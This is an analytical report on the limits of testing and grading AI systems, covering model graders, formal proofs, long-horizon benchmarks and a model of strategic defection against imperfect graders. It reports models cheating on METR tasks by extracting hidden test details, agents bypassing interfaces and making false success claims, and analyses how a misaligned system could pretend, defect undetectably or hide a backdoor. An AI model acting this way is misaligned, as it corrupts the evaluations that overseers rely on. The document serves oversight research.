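A model can grade thousands of pieces of written work overnight, including work that nobody can write a program to check. Patwardhan and colleagues trained one to compare GDPval results as their experts did. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Under the same rough assumptions as before, the model was right about 75% of the time and an expert about 82%, a slightly wider gap. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts, and they don't offer automatic grades for all 220 tasks.

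Model graders may also miss the same kinds of errors as the systems they grade. This happened with the invented patient records in OpenELIS, which only a different model caught.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro measured more recently how well models can help with grading. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then inspected the code for each flagged task, ran tests and examined failed attempts. A researcher read the agents' summaries and decided whether each task was broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before looking at the automatic analysis.

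The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, against 200 in the review with agents. The largest difference was in tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in about 69 tasks, compared with about 30 in the other review. This may be because an overly strict test produces failed attempts that reviewers can investigate, while a missing test does not. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so OpenAI may have missed some broken ones.

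Since a researcher made the final decisions, these numbers measure how people and agents perform together, not how a model would perform as the only grader.

### Later outcomes

Sometimes the best way to grade a result is to wait for its outcome, which can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. For example, a tax authority may reject a claim that the firm's accountants, its software and a grading model had all accepted.

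Work that a system produces in a test usually can't be graded by its later outcome, because nobody acts on it. The main exceptions are tasks such as forecasting, where events unfold regardless of what the system predicts. A tax firm can also have the system redo an old case and compare the new return with the tax authority's ruling. However, that ruling settles only the claims in the original return, so someone else has to judge any different claim the system makes.

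Outcomes in real use are also an imperfect measure of how well a system did a task. A tax authority audits only some returns, so an incorrect return may never cause trouble. Sound investment advice can lose money because the market falls. By the time the overseer has seen enough outcomes to separate luck from skill, they have relied on the system for a long time.

### Is checking easier than doing?

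Delegation often depends on whether checking work takes less effort than doing it. GDPval provides some evidence that it does. An expert needs seven hours to do the average task and a little over one hour to compare two finished results, though two experts will often disagree about which is better.

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* compares how hard it is to produce a result with how hard it is to check it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. A new diet is easy to propose, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

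His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. A task is easy to check in his sense to the extent that it meets five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A grader can check many solutions at the same time.
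- The grade closely follows the quality of the solution.
- A grader can rank solutions by how good they are.

Karpathy, an AI researcher, also considers verifiability the best predictor of what AI can learn to do. If they are right, systems will tend to be strongest at the tasks that are easiest to grade, and scores on those tasks will make systems look better at other tasks than they are. METR gives this as one reason coding benchmarks may overstate how useful agents are.

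Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. He also notes that it would be hard for a benchmark to become popular without meeting the first four conditions. The benchmarks therefore include few tasks that are hard to check, so they are poor evidence about such tasks.

He adds that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anybody can mark a hard mathematics problem, and good test cases do the same for code. But preparation can take a lot of work, as it did for SWE-bench. Its tests need little human time to run, but engineers reviewed them repeatedly and still left many flaws. An overseer who counts only the time for each check will underestimate the work that grading requires.

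A more basic objection to the belief that checking is easier than doing comes from computer science. The belief draws on problems like sudoku, which belong to a class called NP. This class is defined, roughly, as the problems whose solutions are easy to check, but outside it checking can be harder than doing. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it will stop.

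One reply is that an overseer doesn't need a general method, because they can send back any program that is too complicated to judge and ask for one that obviously stops. This works for many ordinary tasks, though it also rejects some good but complicated work. It works less well against a system whose results look obviously fine but aren't. Wei cites a website like Instagram as something any layperson can check quickly, but a layperson can see only whether the photos load, not whether the site stores passwords safely.

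Another reply is that a flaw is much easier to confirm than to find. A reviewer might miss a security hole in 10,000 lines of code but recognise it once somebody points to the line. AI critique uses this by having one model look for faults in another's work. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. OpenAI's audit is evidence that critique is useful in practice, since it used agents to find flaws that had been too expensive to look for by hand. But confirming every fault a critic reports does not show that there are no others, and the agents and engineers differed most on missing tests.

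Checking often doesn't need to be perfect. Peer reviewers miss errors and auditors miss frauds, but a fair chance of being caught still deters people. Tests can work the same way if the grader has some chance of catching each kind of bad result.

### Proofs with and without a machine check

An AI system can write a mathematical proof either for people to read or in a form that a program can check, so mathematics allows a direct comparison between human and automated checking. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on the ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to judge without experts. Each problem came from a specialised field, so few people could check a given answer.

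In August OpenAI published ten more results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. The paper, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, describes each as solving a long-standing open problem or making substantial progress on one. This time the model also translated every argument into Lean, a formal language that lets a program check each step. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript is 249 pages long and that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the word that marks a step without a proof.

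Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at the prices it charged for an earlier model. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help. At that price, a system can produce proofs far faster than specialists can read them, so checking them by machine matters more than it did when proofs were scarce.

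With a Lean proof, experts no longer have to follow every step, but they still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. One of the ten results concerns how densely spheres can fill a high-dimensional space. If the formal definition covered only spheres arranged in a regular grid, Lean would accept a correct proof of a weaker theorem. Reading the statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than reading the proof, but the reader has to understand the problem.

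Lean therefore catches nearly all invalid steps. Its verdict applies to the original problem only if somebody has translated that problem into Lean correctly. It also can't certify a correct argument that nobody has formalised. OpenAI selected the ten results it published, so they don't show how often the model's other proofs are wrong.

### Harm that the grader cannot detect

Most graders have larger gaps than Lean, and a strategic system may use them. In Kovařík and colleagues' original model, a misaligned system could either comply or defect in each episode. They extend the model by letting the system also pretend, which means choosing whichever undetectable behavior best serves its aims. In the tax firm, the system might defect by leaving out income, which the grader always detects, or pretend by claiming baseless research costs, which the grader never detects.

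The system gains more from pretending to comply than from complying, though less than from defecting. Because the grader cannot tell pretending from complying, the system never has a reason to comply.

The earlier formula for the best rate of defection still applies if u now stands for the value of pretending. With 1,000 tests, the system stops defecting openly once pretending is worth at least 1/1,001 as much as open defection. If pretending is worth 0.3, the system pretends in every episode, so it passes every test and all 10,000 real returns contain a false claim. More tests make this outcome more likely because they lower the value at which the system switches to harm that the grader cannot detect.

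The outlook is better if the grader catches even a small share of bad results. Call this share s, and suppose the grader raises no false alarms and the overseer deploys the system only if the grader flags none of N tests. If the system produces bad results at rate p, the earlier expression for the expected number of bad results in 10,000 real uses becomes 10,000 × p(1 − sp)^N. With 1,000 tests, the highest value this can reach for any p is as follows.

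| Share of bad results that the grader catches | Highest expected number of bad results in 10,000 real uses |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 3.7 |
| 10% | about 37 |
| 1% | about 370 |
| 0.1% | about 3,700 |
| None | 10,000 |

If the grader's sensitivity falls from 100% to 10%, the overseer can restore the original limit by running ten times as many tests, but if it falls to zero, more tests won't help and the overseer needs a better grader.

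A grader that catches 90% of bad returns overall may still miss every error of one particular kind, and a strategic system would choose that kind. The firm can check for this by planting known errors in returns and counting how many of each kind the grader finds. This gives it a separate detection rate for wrong sums, missing invoices and unfounded research claims, but not for kinds of error that nobody at the firm has thought of.

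## Why long tasks are harder to simulate and to grade

A task's length, or horizon, is the time a skilled person needs to do it. An accountant might need half an hour to prepare a tax return for an employee with one payslip, but running a company's finance department for a year occupies several people full time. To test an AI system on running the department, an overseer has to pay for much longer episodes. The system also sees more of its surroundings and deals with more people, and mistakes have more time to spread before anyone grades the result.

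### What one attempt costs

XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) contains 108 computer tasks, such as claiming travel expenses, with a median length of about 1.6 hours. One attempt with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 technical tasks. It estimates that GPT-6 Astra cost $397 per task at list prices, though discounts for repeated input would lower this. METR has run longer trials, in which models try to speed up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each of six models could spend up to $10,000 per run.

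Costs can grow faster than running time because an agent sends the model a longer history of its actions with every step. In the trials by Li and colleagues, the first hour accounted for 18% of spending and the third hour for 51%.

Suppose an overseer can spend $100,000 on tests, has a grader that catches every bad result, and rejects any system that produces one. The bound calculated earlier then gives these limits.

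| Kind of test | Cost of one attempt | Attempts for $100,000 | Highest expected number of bad results in 10,000 real uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWORLD 2.0 with Claude Opus 4.8 | $72 | about 1,390 | about 2.6 |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 with GPT-6 Astra | $397 | about 250 | about 15 |
| METR's training task, full budget | $10,000 | 10 | about 350 |

The proportion of real jobs expected to go wrong is the same for any number of uses, so it also applies to year-long jobs, which nobody will ask a system to do 10,000 times. With only ten tests, that proportion could be as high as 3.5%.

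High costs make it harder for the overseer to afford enough tests and limit what the overseer can learn about the grader, though they don't make a test easier to recognise or a result harder to grade. For example, planting 100 known errors in short tax returns takes a few days' work, but planting them in 100 separate sets of annual company accounts, each internally consistent, would be a large project.

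### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed experts on software and reasoning tasks and then gave the same tasks to models. The time the experts needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates the model succeeds half the time.

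To estimate this, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it cannot. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks in its suite that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026. It also changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to score without doing the work. Only five of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

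Five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If a model solves one more of these five, its success rate on them rises by 20 percentage points. The uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

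The result for GPT-5.6 Sol in June depended even more on the grader. METR's estimate was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs where it detected cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had previously evaluated with the same agent software. It considered none of the three figures a reliable measure of the model's abilities.

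These problems affect a suite made mostly of software tasks, which are easier to grade than most office work. METR has since moved towards fewer, more varied tasks. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five tasks over ten business days, including a version of the training contest and a set of conceptual arguments to judge.

In November METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially,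 but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful.

Evaluators can still test open-ended work by having experts judge it, but experts are slow and often disagree. METR also can no longer check most of its estimates of how long tasks take humans by watching someone do the task.

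### More to see and more people to imitate

Agents averaged about 30 steps per task in the first version of OSWorld. In the second, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls. If one in 1,000 simulated replies contained something that never occurs in real use, the agent's chance of encountering at least one would rise from 3% over 30 steps to 27% over 318 calls. To keep the risk at 3%, the evaluator would have to make these flaws about ten times rarer. Longer tasks also involve more facts that have to agree with one another, which would make this even harder.

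How much this matters depends partly on what the system remembers. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes the length of a task from the amount of text a model can take in at once, known as its context. The software around a model can summarise earlier steps and discard the details, so that the model can continue a long task without keeping all the text in its context. A model that no longer has the January invoices will not notice that they contradict the December accounts. But it may also do the job worse, and the overseer would have to discard the same details in real use.

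Making the tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* consistent took considerable work. The benchmark uses 31 custom-built websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, because live sites change their layout, block automated visitors and have histories that nobody can reproduce. Each task starts with files, messages and records that belong to one invented user, with matching dates, amounts and account numbers. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. Interviews with professionals produced good ideas but cost too much to use widely, while tasks proposed by a language model often had unrealistic files or combined unrelated steps.

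Simulating other people is harder than preparing files in advance. When an agent in OSWORLD 2.0 asks the user a question, another model answers from a fixed set of facts. In some tasks, new messages arrive while the agent is working. One purchasing task begins with a set of rules. A chat message then overrides one of them, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. On this task, GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row in the spreadsheet, and Claude Opus 4.7 missed one person's approval.

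The evaluator can write these messages beforehand because the task lasts hours and has a narrow purpose. Over a year, a colleague's next message would depend on what the system had done, including things the evaluator never expected. The colleague might also remember a promise made months earlier or leave the company. Somebody has to play that person consistently, or the system may detect inconsistent replies. Even in OSWORLD 2.0, only ten of the 108 tasks change while the agent works, and only six are built around asking the user for help.

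Real people also make grading harder because they change what counts as a good result. Lee points out that goals may evolve during a project and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. A grader using the requirements from the first week may reject work that is exactly what the client asked for in the tenth.

Agents do not always stay on the pages that the evaluator has made realistic. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of runs and extracted hidden data from an application in about 14%. OSWORLD 2.0 discusses this as a safety problem, but it also matters for realism, because the files behind a simulated bank website may look nothing like a real bank's.

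### Early errors in finished work

Suppose an AI system keeps a bakery's books for a year, and in January it records a new delivery van as a repair. The mistake lowers the year's reported profit, which the system then uses to set a budget and apply for a loan. In December the accounts balance, and a grader who sees only the final documents finds that they agree, because they all contain the same mistake.

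In a longer task, an error has more time to spread in this way, and the system has more chances to cause harm that isn't visible in the finished product. In one OSWORLD 2.0 task, an agent successfully uploaded a software project but exposed a secret access key in one of its files.

OSWORLD 2.0 grades the computer's final state on each task against an average of 27 checkpoints. Programs check most of them, and a language model's judgments determine about 12% of the total score. To test the graders, a coding agent wrote checks for expected solutions, two people completed each task, and several leading models attempted it. Reviewers looked for ways to earn credit without doing the work and for correct solutions that would lose points. For example, a program that checks only the stops on a route could accept a driving route when the user asked for the shortest walk.

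The best configuration, which used Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. Partial credit helps distinguish a nearly finished job from one that went wrong at the start. But an expense claim with 25 of 27 entries correct is still wrong, so an overseer deciding whether to rely on the system needs the full-completion rate.

Full completion also fell with task length. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks under 45 minutes, while no model in the comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes. These results show that long tasks are hard for these models, not that they are hard to test. But they also mean that the tests give overseers no examples of how a system behaves when it completes a long task.

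A grader can find some errors earlier by checking work in progress. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, a program graded each run every 30 minutes for up to three hours. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most were runs on games and puzzles in which a later action had spoiled earlier work. A single grade at the end would not have shown that the agent had once done better.

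The checks also exposed faults in the benchmark. Files from one round of grading could carry over to the next, and hidden grading data could leak between phases. Three other faults had prevented some tasks from receiving any score. Li and colleagues separated the grader from the agent's programs, cleared its files after each check, searched successful runs for signs of access to hidden material, and replaced affected results with results from clean runs.

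On the corrected benchmark, GPT-6 Astra earned at least 95% of the credit on 37 of the 77 tasks, and full credit on 33. GPT-5.6 Sol earned at least 95% on 32. Giving partial credit again made a large difference. On 30 tasks in which a model had to reproduce a program's behaviour, the average score across models was 0.221 when only complete success counted and 0.653 with credit for intermediate stages.

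An overseer cannot replace these checks with the system's own claim that it has finished. The benchmark tested each claim and let the agent continue if it was false. Across all models, 92% of claims came from runs that never passed. GPT-6 Astra first claimed success after a median of seven minutes and averaged 24 claims per unsolved run.

That procedure improves grading but may make the test less realistic. In ordinary use, a program rarely checks work against the right answer and sends it back within minutes, so an agent that keeps getting its work back has evidence of a hidden grader. The overseer could remove this difference by also checking real work at intervals, provided that somebody can judge it before it is finished.

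### Outcomes with many causes

Some long tasks have no finished product that a grader can inspect. If a system chooses a bakery's suppliers and prices for a year, the owner mainly wants to know whether the bakery did better because of those choices. But it may have done better because flour got cheaper or a competitor closed.

Averaging over many bakeries would remove much of this luck. Suppose annual profits at otherwise similar bakeries typically differ by about 20% of the average, and the system raises profits by 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance, the overseer would need about 250 bakeries with the system and 250 without it, for a year. If the typical difference were only 2%, about three bakeries in each group would be enough.

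METR's training contest is a milder case, because evaluators can repeat the measurement on the same hardware. The Decoder reports that apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise after careful checking, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. No one can repeat a real company's year under identical conditions. A simulation could be rerun, but its result would depend on how well the evaluator had modelled customers and competitors.

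Waiting for outcomes therefore makes grading less reliable, even when everyone agrees on the goal. The overseer may also have to decide about a system that its developer replaced during the wait.

### Tasks that only look long

Renaming 1,000 files by hand takes hours, but an AI system can do it with one short script. Finding out why a company's ledger doesn't match its bank statement may take far fewer actions than renaming the files by hand, but each action depends on the result of the one before.

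In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) describe this difference with two measures, work and depth. Work is the number of operations a task needs when the starting situation is fully known. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read the result of one before choosing the next. They estimate work from the number of lines in a reference solution. To measure depth, they tell an agent how many turns it may use, stop it at that limit, and record the smallest limit under which either of two models succeeds.

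One study sampled 734 tasks from six collections used to test or train agents. Of the 296 automatically generated tasks that a model solved, 94% needed no more than three turns. In one collection, the published average was 16.3 turns per task, but the median number needed was one, so a model could usually send every command at once without reading any output. The other turns came from how models tend to work and weren't required by the tasks. Models solved fewer than half of the generated tasks, and some of the unsolved ones, which have no estimate, may need more turns.

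Depth also predicted difficulty better than the number of turns. In the two collections made or reviewed by people, deeper tasks had lower success rates than shallower ones with the same amount of work. Tasks were harder than small, shallow ones only when they combined a lot of work with a lot of depth.

Work and depth probably cause different problems for the overseer. If a firm asks a system to prepare 10,000 separate tax returns, the job is large, but the firm can test the system on one return at a time and grade a random sample of the results. If the system is instead tracing a fraud through a company's records, the job may not divide naturally into parts. The evaluator has to supply a believable reply to whatever the system asks next, and a mistake on the second day affects everything after it.

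Huang and colleagues showed with their own tasks that even deep tasks can be tested. They had an AI agent carry out each part of a task in real software before writing the next, so that later parts depended on earlier ones. This produced 105 tasks, and those that a model could solve had a median depth of 40. The best of six models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded in 47% of its runs. Generation cost about $1.08 per accepted task. When the researchers removed a necessary step from the reference solution, the grader detected the omission in 598 of 604 cases.

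That is a high detection rate for one kind of fault, but it is little evidence of how well other kinds would be detected. The evaluator did not need to invent the software's replies, though, because the software was actually running, and programs could check at the end whether it worked. When the agent has to persuade a supplier or decide what a department should do next year, the evaluator has to invent the replies, and programs can't check whether the result worked.

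### Long tasks that are easy to test

A mathematician may need months to find a proof that a program can check in minutes. The search can take many dependent steps, since each failed attempt suggests the next one. But the problem fits on a page, no colleague has to answer questions, and the finished proof contains every step that matters, so months of false starts can't leave a hidden error in it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem, but a longer search doesn't make that check take longer.

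Large amounts of code can also be graded reliably. The AI-assisted port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust covered 535,496 lines in 11 days, almost 49,000 a day. No small team could read code carefully at that pace. But a port should do what the old program did, so developers can reuse its tests, run both versions on the same input, and compare the results.

Checks of this kind miss differences on inputs that nobody tries, and they count a fault in the old version as correct behaviour. They also cannot show whether people can maintain the new code, and METR's reviewers rejected patches that had passed every test partly because they would be hard to maintain. A port's quality is therefore hard to grade, even though its behaviour is easy to compare with the old version's. A new program of the same size would be harder to grade on both counts, because there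 would be no old version to compare it with.

Data from work inside OpenAI also suggest that length explains only part of the difficulty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents succeeded on their own in 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success differed more between kinds of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for running finished models. These tasks may also differ in length, and the figures measure success rather than how easy the work is to test.

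In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks overstate the length of tasks AI can handle in real work. He attributes this partly to selection, because a benchmark that a program can grade will contain mostly clear-cut tasks. His comparison mixes different models, tasks and standards of success, so it can't show how large the effect is. But the longest tasks that evaluators have built cheaply do show this selection. Nearly all of them run on a computer that can be reset and end with a result that a program can inspect.

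Each attempt at a longer task costs more, and this alone can make the task too expensive for an overseer to test. Most of the other difficulties arise because long tasks in an organisation usually also involve people whose replies somebody has to invent, goals that change, and results with many causes. Short tasks can have the same problems. A manager may need only ten minutes to choose between two job applicants, but it can take years to find out whether the choice was good, and nobody will ever see how the other applicant would have done.

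## Which tasks meet both conditions

A system can misbehave more and still have a clean test record when tests are few and the grader is weak. The calculation below combines the two effects by working out how a strategic system would respond to a grader that catches only some bad results. This extension of the model by Kovařík and colleagues is not in their paper, but the algebra is short enough to check.

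### Combining the number of tests with the quality of the grader

Suppose a system cannot tell tests from real use and, if misaligned, gains nothing by complying (u = 0 in the earlier model). As before, the grader catches a share s of bad results and raises no false alarms, and the overseer deploys the system only if the grader flags none of N tests.

A system that defects with probability p in each episode passes all the tests with probability (1 − sp)^N and then gains p on average from each real use, so it chooses p to maximise

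p(1 − sp)^N.

The slope of this expression is (1 − sp)^N − Nsp(1 − sp)^(N−1), which is zero when 1 − sp = Nsp. So

p = 1 / [s(N + 1)],

or p = 1 if the formula gives a larger number.

Below that cap, the chance of passing is (N/(N + 1))^N, which is close to 37% for any large N and doesn't depend on the grader. Against a weaker grader, the system defects just enough more often to keep its risk of getting caught the same, so halving s doubles defections in real use. The cap applies when tests are few and the grader is weak. With two tests and s = 0.3, for example, the system defects every time and still passes about half the time.

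Suppose an overseer has $1 million to spend on testing a system for one of two uses. The prices and sensitivities in this table are invented.

| | Short code fix | Month-long project |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one test, including grading | $100 | $50,000 |
| Tests for $1 million | 10,000 | 20 |
| Share of bad results that the grader catches | 90% | 30% |
| Chance that the misaligned system passes | 37% | 38% |
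| Bad results in real use, if it passes | about 1 in 10,000 | about 16 in 100 |

The rate for the projects is about 1,400 times as high. Most of the difference comes from the price of a test, since the weaker grader accounts for only a factor of three. Getting the projects down to one bad result in 100 would take 333 tests and about $17 million. Matching the code fixes would take about 30,000 tests and $1.5 billion.

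Unless there are very few tests, p is roughly the cost of one test divided by the product of s and the budget. Better grading that doubles the cost of a test is therefore worthwhile only if it more than doubles the share of bad results the grader catches. That is possible for the projects, but for the code fixes even a perfect grader would justify paying only about 11% more per test.

If the grader wrongly flags one good code fix in 1,000, a sound system will get about ten flags in 10,000 tests. The chance that it gets none is less than one in 20,000, so an overseer who rejected every system with a flag would reject almost every sound one. Counting flags doesn't help either, because a misaligned system that follows the formula adds only about one true flag to the ten false ones. Somebody therefore has to examine each flagged result.

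Reviewing about ten results takes little effort compared with running 10,000 tests, but reviewers make mistakes too. The maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of the human patches that the projects had accepted. If reviewers upheld false flags that often, a sound system would pass the review only about 4% of the time. The real rate is probably higher, because a reviewer looking for a security hole has a clearer standard than one judging whether code is good enough to merge.

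### Where the calculation breaks down

A sensitivity of 90% is optimistic for code fixes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to strengthen the tests for half of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The models wrote tests for relevant code that the original tests never ran. They also wrote plausible but wrong patches that still passed, then wrote tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests.

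Under the stronger standard, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, so 37.8% of its patches were wrong. The original tests had caught about 56% of these (21.2% of all its patches). At that sensitivity (s = 0.56), the rate of bad code fixes rises from 1.1 to 1.8 in 10,000, which is still low.

That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some of the new tests may reject correct patches, although Yu and colleagues tried to loosen any that were tied too closely to the original fix. The estimate may also fall as people search harder for inadequate tests. An earlier attempt, *UTBoost* (2025), found them for only 26 of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

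An average sensitivity also hides which kinds of fault the tests miss. In one problem, a program has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tries only text passwords, so 25 patches that would fail on a numeric password passed. The formula applies only if the system can't tell which faults the tests miss. Tests may also miss faulty additional changes to a program's behaviour, which accounted for 36.4% of the patches that *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) classed as certainly incorrect.

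Sound systems make mistakes too. Even the top agent failed more than a third of the problems under the stronger tests, so an overseer who rejected a system after one failed fix would reject every system. The formula is useful only for faults that a sound system would almost never produce, such as a hidden way around a password check. The SWE-bench studies don't measure how many of these faults the tests would catch, because nobody had told the agents to hide anything.

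Realism matters even more, because a system that sometimes finds proof that it is in real use can pass every test by defecting only when it finds that proof. With this grader, that becomes its best plan once the share of real uses containing such proof reaches 1/(1 + sN), which is one in 9,001 for the code fixes and one in seven for the projects. But a month of emails and news could easily contain such proof in nearly every real project. The system would then pass all 20 tests and defect in nearly every real project, so the figure of 16 in 100 is optimistic.

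The overseer also doesn't know u, but the earlier bound on the expected number of bad results holds for any u. Before testing begins, that bound is about six bad results per 100 planned projects and 0.4 per 10,000 code fixes.

These are averages over the inputs that occur in real use. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) point out in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that random tests can establish average performance on a known source of inputs, however the system works internally. An overseer who wants a separate estimate for each of 50 kinds of client may need about 50 times as many tests, unless one mixture of files covers all the kinds reasonably well.

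Correctness on every input is much harder to establish. A program with 40 yes-or-no inputs has about a trillion possible input combinations. If it is wrong on a million of these, only about one random test in a million will reveal an error. Wu and colleagues prove that, for some broad classes of systems, choosing the tests more cleverly does not solve this problem. Errors this rare barely change average performance, so an overseer may be able to tolerate them, unless someone who profits from an error can choose the input, such as a fraudster who knows which invoice triggers a wrong payment.

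### Ten tasks compared

*The Argument* places travel tips among the tasks that need little information, and business strategy and autonomous research among those that need a lot. Nobody seems to have rated ordinary office work on a common scale, so most entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Task | Information needed | Grader | Delay before the outcome is clear | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
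| Formal proof | Often a page | Program, plus an expert who checks the statement | Minutes to hours | Testable |
| Code fix with tests | One project's code, which the evaluator can copy | Tests, with gaps | Minutes, or months for hidden faults | Testable for ordinary errors |
| Translation | One document and its purpose | Bilingual expert | Hours to days | Mostly testable |
| Tax return | From one payslip to hundreds of documents | Arithmetic for sums, specialists for disputed claims | Up to several years | Testable for simple clients |
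| Code migration | A whole program, which the evaluator can copy | Comparison with the old version | Days for behaviour, months for upkeep | Testable for behaviour on ordinary inputs |
| Customer support | The account, company rules and the customer's replies | Rules for refunds, people for the rest | Days to weeks | Testable one reply at a time |
| Market report | Current prices and news | Sources for facts, later events for forecasts | Months | Testable for facts only |
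| Clinical advice | Medical history, test results and the patient's answers | Doctors, who may disagree | Days to years | Testable for narrow questions |
| Business strategy | The company, its staff and its competitors | No agreed grader | Years | Not testable |
| AI research | Earlier papers, code and the results of each experiment | Programs for some parts, experts for the rest | Months to years | Not testable as a whole |

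Translation is one of the more testable tasks, partly because the overseer can easily measure how well the grader catches errors. Removing the word "not" from 100 translated contracts takes an afternoon, and the share of these changes that a reviewer notices directly estimates s for that type of error. Grading is harder when tone matters as much as meaning. For example, two good translators may disagree about whether an airline's apology to its passengers has been translated well.

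The tax firm can split a borderline task into two clearer ones by sorting its clients. It can test the system on clients with a single payslip and leave multinational groups to specialists. The sorting has to be reliable, though, and if the AI system does it, the system also controls which of its own returns are checked less thoroughly.

In a code migration, comparing the new program's outputs with the old one's will find many unintentional mistakes. But the two programs can agree on a billion random inputs even if the new one contains a backdoor that opens only for a single 20-character password.

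For customer support, an evaluator can replay real chats and grade the next reply, much as OpenAI did with ChatGPT conversations. To continue the chat past that reply, the evaluator must invent the customer's response. Programs can check whether a promised refund follows the company's rules. Customer ratings are a poor substitute for this check because customers may give high ratings to promises the company won't keep.

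Market reports can be tested realistically but are hard to grade reliably. As long as the system only reads and never trades, an evaluator can request a report on today's market, using real news, and throw it away. But an analyst can check every figure against its source and still miss that the report left out the one competitor that matters. Later prices are a poor basis for grading because they depend heavily on luck.

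Some clinical questions meet both conditions, but others don't. A question about whether two drugs interact dangerously fits in a sentence and usually has a reference answer. To find out why a patient is tired, a model has to ask questions that the original doctor may never have asked, so an evaluator who replays the case has to invent the patient's answers. The patient's eventual outcome is weak evidence of the advice's quality, since many patients recover after bad advice and some get worse after good advice.

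### AI research as a hard case

Some AI research is easy to grade because a program can measure how quickly a model trains or how many questions it answers correctly. Choosing what to investigate and deciding when the evidence has settled a question are harder to grade.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this harder part with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. Each paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

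One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect changes in tabular data that make a model's predictions less reliable. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, separate credit for rented processors, and web access. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments, and typeset full papers. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the research engineering.

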